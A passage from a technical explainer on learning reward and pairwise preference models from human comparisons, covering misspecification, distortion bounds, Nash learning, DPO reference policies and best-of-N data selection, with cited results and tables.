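Shirali and colleagues also used a real survey question, in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party, then calculated weighted win rates. Moving 20% of the probability between the four answers changed which one ranked first. So the effect can occur without contrived opinions, but the pairwise choices came from a model fitted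 to survey answers, and nobody compared two chatbot responses.

No candidate distribution guarantees that the learned reward equals the population's average reward. Procaccia and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to recover that average, even with unlimited data from two annotators who each follow Bradley–Terry. The response with the highest win rate can therefore have a lower average utility than another response. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds this loss.

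Disagreement is one form of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and the instructions they were following. In HH-RLHF, raters labeled half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

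To measure the hidden context, they also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. Merging datasets with different instructions is therefore likely to cause misspecification.

Limited attention can also make raters' choices violate the Bradley–Terry model, even when most raters choose the better response in every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example in which A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Raters easily see that B is better than C and choose it 88% of the time. They often miss what makes A better, so they prefer it to each of the others only 60% of the time. When every pair is sampled equally often, the reward model ranks B first. If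 raters were equally careless about every pair, the ranking would stay correct, because all the rewards would shrink by the same factor.

The most obvious violation is intransitivity, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Munos and colleagues describe three raters who each rank the same three responses, but whose combined votes form such a cycle, with each response beating the next by two to one.

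Language models that label data can be inconsistent on their own. When *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested them as judges of long answers to questions, the rate of preference loops was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Some of these loops could be chance, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that, in nearly all of its tests, sampling noise around a single ranking could not explain language models' choices. The inconsistency remained significant after controlling for the order of the options and their labels. A pipeline can avoid loops by having the judge score every response and deriving the pairs from the scores, as UltraFeedback did with GPT-4, but it then relies on the scores being meaningful.

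The last source is a model class that is too small. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can cause a reversal even when the raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly and data are unlimited. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the policy has only one adjustable parameter and can express only rewards of approximately $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO sets $\alpha$ close to 1 to match their one-point gap, and the second response, the best of the three, gets the lowest reward. If most comparisons are between the first and second responses, $\alpha$ is close to −0.5 and the second response correctly ranks first.

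Reward models with billions of parameters are much more flexible, but they still can't score every string independently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that the need to generalize across prompts and responses obscures the Borda rule in practice. It is hard to tell how often limited capacity alone causes a reversal in a large reward model. It is safer to assume that disagreement and hidden context are present, because almost every dataset pools many raters without identifying them in the reward model's input.

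### How much misfit real data show

The best direct measurement for human raters comes from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, which examined 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). It separated the log odds of winning into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they cannot. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, a small but statistically significant increase over the 2.5% expected from sampling noise. After a correction for noise, using scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, equivalent to a typical error of about two percentage points in win probability for an evenly matched pair.

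That should reassure developers whose candidates differ clearly in quality, and worry those choosing between near-equals. The study may also understate or overstate the problem for reward models. It gave each language model one score across all prompts, so opposite misfits on different prompts could cancel out, but pooling prompts and raters can also create loops that make the misfit look larger. The largest estimated misfit was on coding prompts, where judging a response takes more care.

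A team could run the same check on responses to a single prompt, but the check needs many more labels than datasets usually have. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, it would take about 130 labels on each of the three pairs to distinguish the sum of the log odds around the loop from zero by two standard errors. A more realistic test is to collect several labels on every pair within a set of three or four responses and pool the results over similar prompts.

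Filtering can keep such a test from detecting the misfit. If a comparison is part of a loop and contradicts a reward model trained on human-checked labels, the pipeline of Liu and colleagues corrects or down-weights it. Some of these loops are surely mistakes, but the correction can also remove loops that reflect real disagreement.

### Limited data

With a finite number of comparisons, the candidate distribution matters even if Bradley–Terry holds and the model class is large enough. Suppose a team draws 10,000 pairs independently. A response with a probability of 1% is compared with another response in about 200 of them. If those comparisons are close and the other rewards are known, the standard error of its estimated reward is about 0.14 points. If its probability is 0.01%, it appears in about two comparisons and the standard error is 1.4 points, so a poor response can get a very high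 estimated reward by chance.

Pukdee and colleagues generalize this with a quantity called connectivity. It is the smallest ratio, over all pairs of reward functions in the model class, of their disagreement on the training data to their disagreement on responses from the target distribution. If connectivity is low, two reward functions can look almost identical in training and differ widely in use. Their upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity. Accuracy also depends on the margin, the size of the true reward gaps, because a small error can reverse only a small gap.

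One experiment trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested all four models on UltraFeedback prompts, using labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Learned margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

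The two datasets that emphasize safety had low connectivity to the general-purpose test and did worst. SHP had the highest connectivity but did worse than UltraFeedback, whose margins were larger. The pattern fits the theory, but the four datasets also differ in their prompts and raters, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the response distribution.

More comparisons from the same distribution reduce this kind of error, but they can't remove misspecification. In a synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, increasing the data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons cut the average error in predicted preferences from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when Bradley–Terry held. When it didn't hold, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the learned rewards came as close to the best available fit as they did in the first case.

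## Choosing between a reward model and a pairwise preference model

A reward model depends on the candidate distribution because it has to summarize each response's results against many opponents in one number. Munos and colleagues avoid this by training a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then train a policy to win comparisons scored by that model, which they call Nash learning from human feedback. In theory, the candidate distribution doesn't affect the result, but in practice it still has some effect, and the approach takes more compute to run.

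### Why an ideal pairwise model doesn't depend on the opponents

Training a pairwise model minimizes the same weighted average of KL divergences as training a reward model, but a sufficiently flexible pairwise model can fit each pair separately. With unlimited data, its best prediction for every pair in the data is simply

$$\hat P(y \succ y' \mid x) = P(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

which makes every divergence zero, so the weights on the pairs no longer matter. Nothing in this solution averages over the opponents that $y$ happened to face.

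In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a pairwise model would learn all three win rates correctly, no matter how often the generator produces C.

These probabilities don't yet determine which response to give. Munos and colleagues look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. This describes a game in which two players each choose a policy. If both choose $\pi^*$, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Because both players have the same options, $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the example, $\pi^*$ always gives B, which beats both alternatives, whereas the reward model ranked A first under equal sampling.

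When no single response beats all the others, the equilibrium is a mixture. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of raters who each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. The first group prefers the second response to the first, the second group prefers the first to the third, and the third group prefers the third to the second. If the groups are equally large, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. If the first group shrinks to 31.3% of raters and the others grow equally, the probabilities change slightly, to 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3%. With these unequal groups, a policy that maximizes a reward learned from equally sampled pairs would always give the first response. It would switch entirely to the second if the first group became slightly larger than the others.

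### How much average utility comparisons can lose

A policy that wins comparisons may still serve users poorly on average, because a majority's slight preference can outvote a minority's strong one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure this loss. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that a user prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

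$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$$

The paper calls $\beta$ the temperature, although a higher value makes choices less random. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one that sets the penalty strength in the RLHF objective. At $\beta = 5$, a user chooses a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of cases. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the learned policy's average utility, for whichever population of users makes this ratio largest. With a distortion of 2, the policy could deliver as little as half of the best achievable average utility.

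Even with unlimited data, no method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. At $\beta = 5$ this is 2.5 × 1.0067/0.9933, or about 2.53.

The proof constructs a population in which both responses in any comparison are equally likely to win. At $\beta = 5$, suppose that 2.47% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The comparison data then can't reveal which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for the others, a ratio of 2.53. The loss occurs because the logistic curve is steepest near zero, so a weak preference affects choices more, relative to its size, than a strong one.

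Nash learning achieves this lower bound. For utilities between 0 and 1, the logistic curve satisfies

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14\,\bar u(y) - \ell\,\bar u(y')\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

where $\bar u$ is average utility across users. Now let $y$ come from the Nash policy and $y'$ from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side averages to zero or more. The best policy's average utility can therefore be at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's, which equals the lower bound above.

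The argument does not use the candidate distribution, so with unlimited data the guarantee holds for any distribution that gives every pair of responses a positive probability. It also holds for any reference policy and any limit on KL divergence from that policy, if the comparison is with the best policy within the limit.

### Where reward-based training does worse

Without a KL limit, and with independently drawn pairs, reward-based training has a distortion of at most the square of the Nash bound, which is 6.4 at $\beta = 5$. For large $\beta$, its distortion is at least about $\beta$, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning. Adding a KL limit makes its worst-case distortion at least exponential in $\beta$.

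For example, suppose that $\beta = 5$, that 3% of users value response E at 1 and both D and F at 0, and that the other 97% value F at 1, D at 0.2 and E at 0. E then beats F 3.6% of the time, and D beats F 3.2% of the time. If F makes up 99% of the candidates, and D and E 0.5% each, E has a higher weighted win rate than D and gets a higher reward, but users choosing directly between D and E would pick D 71% of the time.

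This matters only when the policy can't put much probability on F. Suppose the reference policy gives D and E about half the time each, and F with vanishingly small probability. A KL limit of 0.69 nats then lets the policy move almost all its probability to D or to E, but hardly any to F. Reward-based training chooses E, even though D's average utility is 0.194, about 6.5 times E's 0.03. In the proof, the minority shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ grows, while D's value to the majority falls only in proportion to $1/\beta$.

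The example requires an extreme mismatch, in which the reference policy almost never produces the most common candidate. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the candidate distribution and the reference policy are the same. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports a later result from *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues). If a pipeline draws both responses independently from the reference policy and clips the fitted rewards before training, distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, as it does for Nash learning. The exponential result is therefore a better reason to keep the candidates close to the reference policy than to abandon reward models.

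The distortion can be unbounded even without a KL limit when pairs are correlated, meaning that the choice of one response affects which response it is compared with. The proof uses three equally large groups of users and a chain of responses. The first response is worth 1/3 to everyone. Each new response is worth nothing to the group that valued the previous one most, and each of the other two groups gains slightly less than half of that group's loss. Average utility falls at every step, but two of the three groups gain, so the new response narrowly beats the previous one. These are the first four responses at $\beta = 5$.

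| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

If nearly all comparisons are between neighbors in the chain, the reward model fits them closely and gives each response a higher reward than the one before. It predicts that users would choose the fourth response over the first 58% of the time, but they would do so only 44% of the time. A policy that maximizes this reward returns the last response, whose average utility can be made as close to zero as desired by making the chain long enough.

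Real preferences probably don't follow this pattern exactly, but a pipeline that compares each new checkpoint only with the previous one would produce similar pairs. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which samples new and highly ranked models more often.

### How a distribution gets back in

The guarantee for Nash learning assumes that the win rates are known, but real pairwise models estimate them from limited data. If one comparison in 10,000 is between the first and fourth responses in the chain, 100,000 comparisons include about ten of that pair. The standard error of its win rate is then about 16 percentage points, which is too large to tell 44% from 58%. The finite-data version of the guarantee has an error term that depends on the probability of the rarest response. With one comparison per user, making that response ten times rarer requires roughly 100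 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The model has to extrapolate the win rates of pairs that never appear in the data.

Limited capacity has a similar effect because a neural network shares parameters across pairs. If it cannot represent every preference, training again produces a compromise that favors frequent pairs. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that both limits make the learned preference model depend on the data distribution. They expect this dependence to be much weaker than for a reward model, which is plausible, but they did not design their experiment to test it.

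The pairwise model's extra flexibility doesn't always make it more accurate. Zhang and Ranganath trained both kinds of model on two datasets, with labels from a separate "oracle" judge. The pairwise model was more accurate on HH-RLHF (85.2% vs. 81.4%), but the reward model was more accurate on OpenAssistant (82.8% vs. 80.5%), where the original labels come from overall rankings.

The trained policy also depends on the reference policy. Munos and colleagues penalize both players in the game for diverging from it, as RLHF penalizes its single policy. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, B is preferred to A 55% of the time, and the penalty strength is 0.1. The equilibrium then multiplies the reference policy's odds of B by $e^{0.05/0.1}$, or 1.65. If the reference policy gives B 50% of the time, the trained policy gives it 62% of the time; if the reference policy gives B 20% of the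 time, the trained policy gives it 29% of the time, even though the preference model is perfect in both cases.

Finally, the objective itself needs an opponent. Zhang and Ranganath ask which ways of scoring a policy respect preference data. They require that a score rise with the probability of winning a single comparison, and that it weight prompts, the policy's responses and the opponent's responses by how often they occur. They prove that the only scores meeting both requirements have the form

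$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim q}\big[\,h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\,\big]$$

averaged over prompts, where $h$ is any increasing function and $q$ is a chosen opponent distribution, which they call the anchor. When $h$ leaves probabilities unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate against $q$.

If Bradley–Terry holds and there is no KL penalty, the same policy is best against every anchor. Otherwise, the best policy can depend on the anchor, just as the winner depended on C's share of the candidates in the example with A, B and C. A team that trains a policy to beat a fixed opponent therefore has to choose a base measure even if its pairwise model is perfect. The choice is at least explicit, and the team can change it without collecting new labels.

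Nash learning replaces the fixed anchor with an opponent that is also optimized to win. Zhang and Ranganath point out that this is one of many possible games. For example, replacing the win probability with its logarithm gives a game in which one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss.

### Guarantees for groups of users

The distortion bound concerns average utility over all users, so some groups can still do badly. Brodkey and colleagues extend it to a policy that can use information such as a user's account settings to give different groups different responses. Their algorithm matches the Nash bound for every group at once, even if the groups overlap, relative to the best single mixture of responses for each group. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users.

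The algorithm divides each comparison's contribution by the known probability of selecting that pair. The selection rule therefore affects how much data is needed, but not the quantity being estimated. With $m$ possible responses, the amount of data needed is proportional to $m(m-1)/2$ if the pipeline picks pairs uniformly, and to $m-1$ if one response comes from the current policy and the other is drawn uniformly from the rest. For 30 responses, these factors are 435 and 29. The method works with a short list of responses to a fixed prompt, so it doesn't directly apply to open-ended text.

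Brodkey and colleagues tested it with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The worst distortion among six overlapping groups averaged 1.08 for their method and 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning did worse than random choice for its worst-off group, although it raised average utility in the whole population. The researchers picked the groups partly for their differing preferences, after seeing some of the data, so the gap may be smaller for other groups. The simulated choices also followed the ratings without noise, a case in which the theory gives no finite bound. Distortion was still low, which suggests that typical losses can be far below the worst case.

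### Practical costs

A reward model scores 16 responses with 16 evaluations, and the scores give a complete ranking. A pairwise preference model takes 120 evaluations to compare every pair, and the results may contain loops, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A team can reduce the number of evaluations by comparing each response with only a few others, but then it has to choose which ones.

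Solving the game also complicates training. The main algorithm of Munos and colleagues samples one response from the current policy and a second from a mixture of the current and reference policies. It uses the preference model's predicted probability that the first response wins as the reward. Generating each token of the second response requires running both policies. The algorithm's convergence proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, which a language model can't do.

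On a summarization task judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large, the best version of this algorithm won 59.8% of comparisons against a policy trained on a reward model. A version that trained only against the fixed starting policy won 14.8%. It also beat the starting policy less often than any other trained policy did, so the KL penalty or the optimization probably contributed to its poor result. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show which approach is better, because the two approaches used different learned models and they did little tuning.

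Zhang and Ranganath found that how well the objective was optimized mattered more than which objective was chosen. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using many combinations of objective, penalty and preference estimator, and no objective consistently performed best. Even training on the oracle judge's own preferences did not reliably help. In one setting on HH-RLHF, the policy trained on a reward model beat the starting policy 70% of the time, while the one trained on the oracle's preferences beat it only 42% of the time. How low the training loss fell predicted the final win rate much better than the choice of preference estimator did.

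Randomized responses are a smaller drawback, since language models normally sample their responses. But if preferences form a cycle, always giving the most likely response discards the mixture that the guarantee depends on. Two users who ask the same question may also get substantively different answers, which is reasonable for matters of taste but harder to justify when a product needs a consistent policy.

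A reward model is the sensible default for a team that can draw independent pairs from roughly its reference policy and finds that the model fits repeated labels well. A pairwise model is more attractive when raters' preferences form strong cycles, or when a rule the team can't change selected the pairs, as long as the data include enough of the pairs that matter.

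## Choosing the generator and the selection rule for candidate responses

A team that keeps an ordinary reward model still has to choose which model writes the candidate responses (the generator) and how to pick a winner and a loser from them. Both choices affect the learned reward, and for some designs a short formula gives the exact effect.

### The reward as a density ratio

As in the earlier South African example, the fitted reward is $\log(p_+/p_-)$ when winners come from $p_+$ and losers independently from $p_-$. This follows from counting the two ways a pair can enter the data. Either $y$ is the winner and $y'$ the loser, with probability $p_+(y)\,p_-(y')$, or the reverse, with probability $p_+(y')\,p_-(y)$. The odds that $y$ is the winner are therefore

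$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)} = \frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(y')/p_-(y')}$$

and the Bradley–Terry model sets the logarithm of these odds equal to the reward difference.

The reward here is the log of the winners' density relative to the losers', so the losers' distribution is the base measure. A response that makes up 30% of winners and 10% of losers gets a reward of ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A response that makes up 1% of winners and 0.01% of losers gets ln 100 ≈ 4.6, even if nobody would call it the better answer.

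Pukdee and colleagues point out that the same ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, a method that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. They also use the formula in reverse. To teach a reward model a chosen reward $r^*$, a team can take any loser distribution $p_-$ and draw winners with probability proportional to $e^{r^*}p_-$. The model learns the same reward whichever loser distribution is used, but some need more data. In a synthetic test, they varied the losers from mostly poor responses to mostly strong ones. Both extremes lowered connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons constrain the reward on the test distribution, and accuracy was poor when connectivity was low.

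The formula requires the winning and losing responses to be independent. They aren't independent when a rater compares two candidates, even if the generator drew the candidates independently, because whether one wins depends on the other. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may also fit badly when someone creates the winner by editing the loser.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, also interpret the reward as a density, but they start from the rater. Suppose a rater has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ over responses, and chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability

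$$\frac{p^*(y)}{p^*(y)+p^*(y')}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $r = \log p^*$. With enough data and a flexible reward model, $e^{r}$ is therefore proportional to $p^*$ for any comparison distribution that covers every pair.

The base measure in this version counts every string as one unit. This tends to favor short responses, because a response's probability is a product of token probabilities and so shrinks with length. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated rater. The model rarely writes short sentences, yet the formula made it choose sentences of at most 20 tokens over sentences of at least 30 tokens 97% of the time. When they raised each probability to the power of one over the sentence's length, the figure fell to 5%. Dividing by another model's probability for the same sentence would also remove much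 of the length effect, since that probability shrinks with length too.

### The reference policy as base measure in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a ratio of this kind. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

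$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining term, called the implicit reward, into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly. They prove that this form can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, for any reference policy.

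With a flexible enough policy and unlimited data, replacing the reference policy therefore changes the trained policy but not the fitted reward gaps. Suppose raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, a reward gap of 1.1, and $\beta$ is 1. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, the trained policy gives A 75% of the time. If the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time, the trained policy gives it 25% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, both trained policies give A more than 99.9% of the time, so the reference policy hardly matters in this example.

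When a pipeline draws winners and losers independently, combining the two formulas gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the losers come from the reference policy, the denominator cancels and the trained policy equals the winners' distribution. If the losers come from another model, the trained policy overproduces responses that are more likely under the reference policy than under that model. Such mismatches are easy to create. For example, *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) compares several ways of constructing the losers while keeping the same frozen model as the reference policy.

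The reference policy also affects how much weight training gives each pair. DPO's gradient weights a pair by $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, all implicit rewards are zero and every pair starts with a weight of one half. With a different reference policy, a pair starts with a weight above one half if the reference policy favors the winner more strongly than the starting policy does. *Pre-DPO* (2025) uses this effect by taking a model already trained on the preference data as the reference policy. This consistently improved results, and worked better when that model had trained on the same half of UltraFeedback as the policy. However, it requires training an extra model.

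Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback using different reference policies. The table gives their length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, at the best value of $\beta$ in each case.

| Model trained | Before DPO | Reference: itself | Reference: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Reference: Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
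|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57% | 16.25% | 20.25% | 15.37% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50% | 10.46% | 7.85% | 11.17% |

Mistral-7B improved most with a stronger reference policy built on the same base model. Llama 3 was the strongest model on the benchmark, but it was a worse reference policy for Mistral-7B than Mistral-7B itself. Llama 3's benefit to Tulu is too small to be convincing, because the benchmark has only 804 prompts and a standard error of about one point. The best $\beta$ was 0.01 or 0.02 when each model was its own reference policy and 1.0 with the best replacement, so a team that changes the reference policy should also retune $\beta$.

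Methods that drop the reference policy still have a base measure. Liu, Liu and Cohan prove that using $\beta\log\pi$ as the reward amounts to maximizing reward plus $\beta$ times the policy's entropy. Entropy is the negative KL divergence to a measure that gives every string a weight of one, so this measure replaces the reference policy. With this objective, Mistral-7B's win rate was 12.84%, and its responses were about twice as long as with ordinary DPO.

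A team can also use the implicit reward to score new responses instead of training a separate reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the two were about equally accurate on data like the training data. Under five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate than the separate model on average and up to 7% less accurate in the worst case.

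Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced much of the accuracy gap between implicit rewards and ordinary reward models to wording. The implicit reward was less accurate than an ordinary reward model when they paraphrased or translated the test responses, but it did as well or better when the topic changed to mathematics or code. An ordinary reward model scores an internal representation of the whole response, whereas the implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens. Raising the implicit reward for one response can therefore leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. Since models word the same content differently, an ordinary reward model is the safer choice for scoring another generator's responses.

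### What best-of-N selection teaches

In best-of-N selection, a pipeline draws $N$ responses from the candidate distribution $\mu$ and a judge picks the best as the winner. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, by the same researchers who proved the density-ratio result, derives the reward that a model learns from such data. In the simplest case, the pipeline draws the loser separately from $\mu$, the judge never makes mistakes, and no two different responses are equally good.

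Let $F(y)$ be the quantile of $y$, the probability that a random candidate is no better than $y$. For $y$ to win, all $N$ draws must be no better than $y$, and at least one of them must be $y$ itself. The winners' distribution is therefore

$$p_+(y) = F(y)^N - \big(F(y)-\mu(y)\big)^N$$

When each response has a small probability, as long responses do, this is approximately $N\mu(y)F(y)^{N-1}$. Dividing by the losers' distribution, $\mu(y)$, leaves $NF(y)^{N-1}$. The reward gap between two responses is then

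$$r(y)-r(y') \approx (N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

If the losers are instead the worst of a separate set of $N$ draws, each response's reward becomes $N-1$ times the log odds of its quantile, $\log\frac{F}{1-F}$, apart from a constant. The table compares the two designs.

| Quantiles of the two responses | Gap, random loser, N = 4 | Gap, random loser, N = 16 | Gap, worst-of-N loser, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
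| 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.76 | 8.82 | 6.59 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 4.51 | 22.56 | 10.75 |
| 0.99 and 0.9 | 0.29 | 1.43 | 7.19 |

A better response has a higher quantile, so the learned reward keeps the true order. But it is a poor guide to how much better one response is than another, because the true rewards enter the formula only through their ranks. At $N=4$, the learned rewards of two responses at quantiles 0.9 and 0.5 differ by 1.76 whether their true rewards differ by a little or a lot.

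The choice of $N$ also affects later training. Moving from 4 to 16 candidates multiplies every reward gap by five, so $\beta$ must also be five times as large to give the same policy. If the generator is also the reference policy, the ideal policy is proportional to $\mu F^{(N-1)/\beta}$. At $N=4$ and $\beta=0.1$, this policy matches the distribution of the best of 31 draws, which is much stronger selection than taking the best of 4.

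Changing the generator to produce more responses of intermediate quality can move the lower response in a pair from quantile 0.5 to 0.2, which raises the reward gap at $N=4$ from 1.76 to 4.51. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* calls the probability of producing a response between two others in quality their between-mass, and recommends increasing it for the pairs that matter most. The gap also depends on where the pair falls in the quality distribution. With random losers, the gap between quantiles 0.5 and 0.1 is nearly three times the gap between 0.9 and 0.5, although the between-mass is 0.4 in both cases. Random losers therefore compress the differences between excellent responses, which worst-of-N losers preserve much better.

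### Larger margins, fewer kinds of comparison

A larger $N$ widens the margin between the two responses, which makes their order easier to learn, but it also reduces the variety of comparisons. If the losers are drawn at random, both responses come from the worse half of the generator's output with probability $0.5^{N+1}$. In 10,000 comparisons, that is about 1,250 pairs at $N=2$, about 310 at $N=4$ and probably none at $N=16$. As $N$ grows, almost every pair compares the best available response with a random one, or with the worst one if the losers are the worst of $N$.

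*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* combines the two effects in a lower bound on accuracy, which holds with high probability for randomly drawn losers:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\!\left(\left|\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}\right| \ge k+\frac{M}{N}\right) - \frac{D\,C(n)}{N^2k^2\lambda}$$

Here the probability is over test pairs, $k$ can be any positive number, $M$ and $D$ are constants, and $\lambda$ is connectivity. $C(n)$ measures how hard it is to fit the model class with $n$ comparisons, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. Increasing $N$ helps by raising the $N^2$ in the denominator but hurts by lowering $\lambda$. When there are many comparisons, $C(n)$ is already small, so increasing $N$ helps less.

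The theory is less clear about how fast connectivity falls as $N$ grows. The proven lower bound shrinks exponentially with $N$, but the upper bound when the losing response is chosen at random includes a term that doesn't depend on $N$, so connectivity could level off. This is plausible because comparing every response with the best one still links them all. In experiments on synthetic data and UltraFeedback, connectivity fell as $N$ grew.

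### Why real pipelines fit the theory only approximately

Most pipelines take the loser from the same $N$ candidates as the winner, either at random (best-versus-random) or by choosing the worst (best-versus-worst). The winner and loser are then not independent, so the exact formula does not hold.

A separately drawn loser is better than the best of $N$ with probability $1/(N+1)$, or 20% at $N=4$. In these pairs the worse response is labeled the winner, which keeps the fitted reward gaps finite. When both responses come from the same set and the judge is perfect, the better response always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow. The size of the learned gaps then depends on the limits of the model class, the penalty on large rewards and when training stops.

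As $N$ grows, reversals become rare even with separate losers, so the designs converge. For a convex class of bounded reward functions, the average squared difference in margins is at most proportional to $1/(N-1)$ for best-versus-random and falls exponentially with $N$ for best-versus-worst. These bounds justify the approximation in the limit, but not at the values of $N$ that teams use. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, the constants in the best-versus-random proof are so large that the bound rules nothing out until $N$ is in the thousands.

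Real judges also make mistakes. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked several public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, with an independent reward model, which agreed with the recorded winner in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements are surely the reward model's own errors. Mistakes keep the score gaps finite, but they can make the data impossible to fit exactly. If a judge is wrong a quarter of the time on every pair, fitting each pair requires a gap of 1.1. Three responses can't all be 1.1 apart from each other, so the learned scores again depend on the comparison distribution.

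Pipelines often add further rules. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that sampled four responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, scored them with another language model and paired the highest with the lowest. The pipeline discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, and required a minimum score gap for safety data. These filters are sensible precautions against length bias and ambiguous labels, but the quantile formula no longer gives the learned reward after such filtering.

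### What the experiments found

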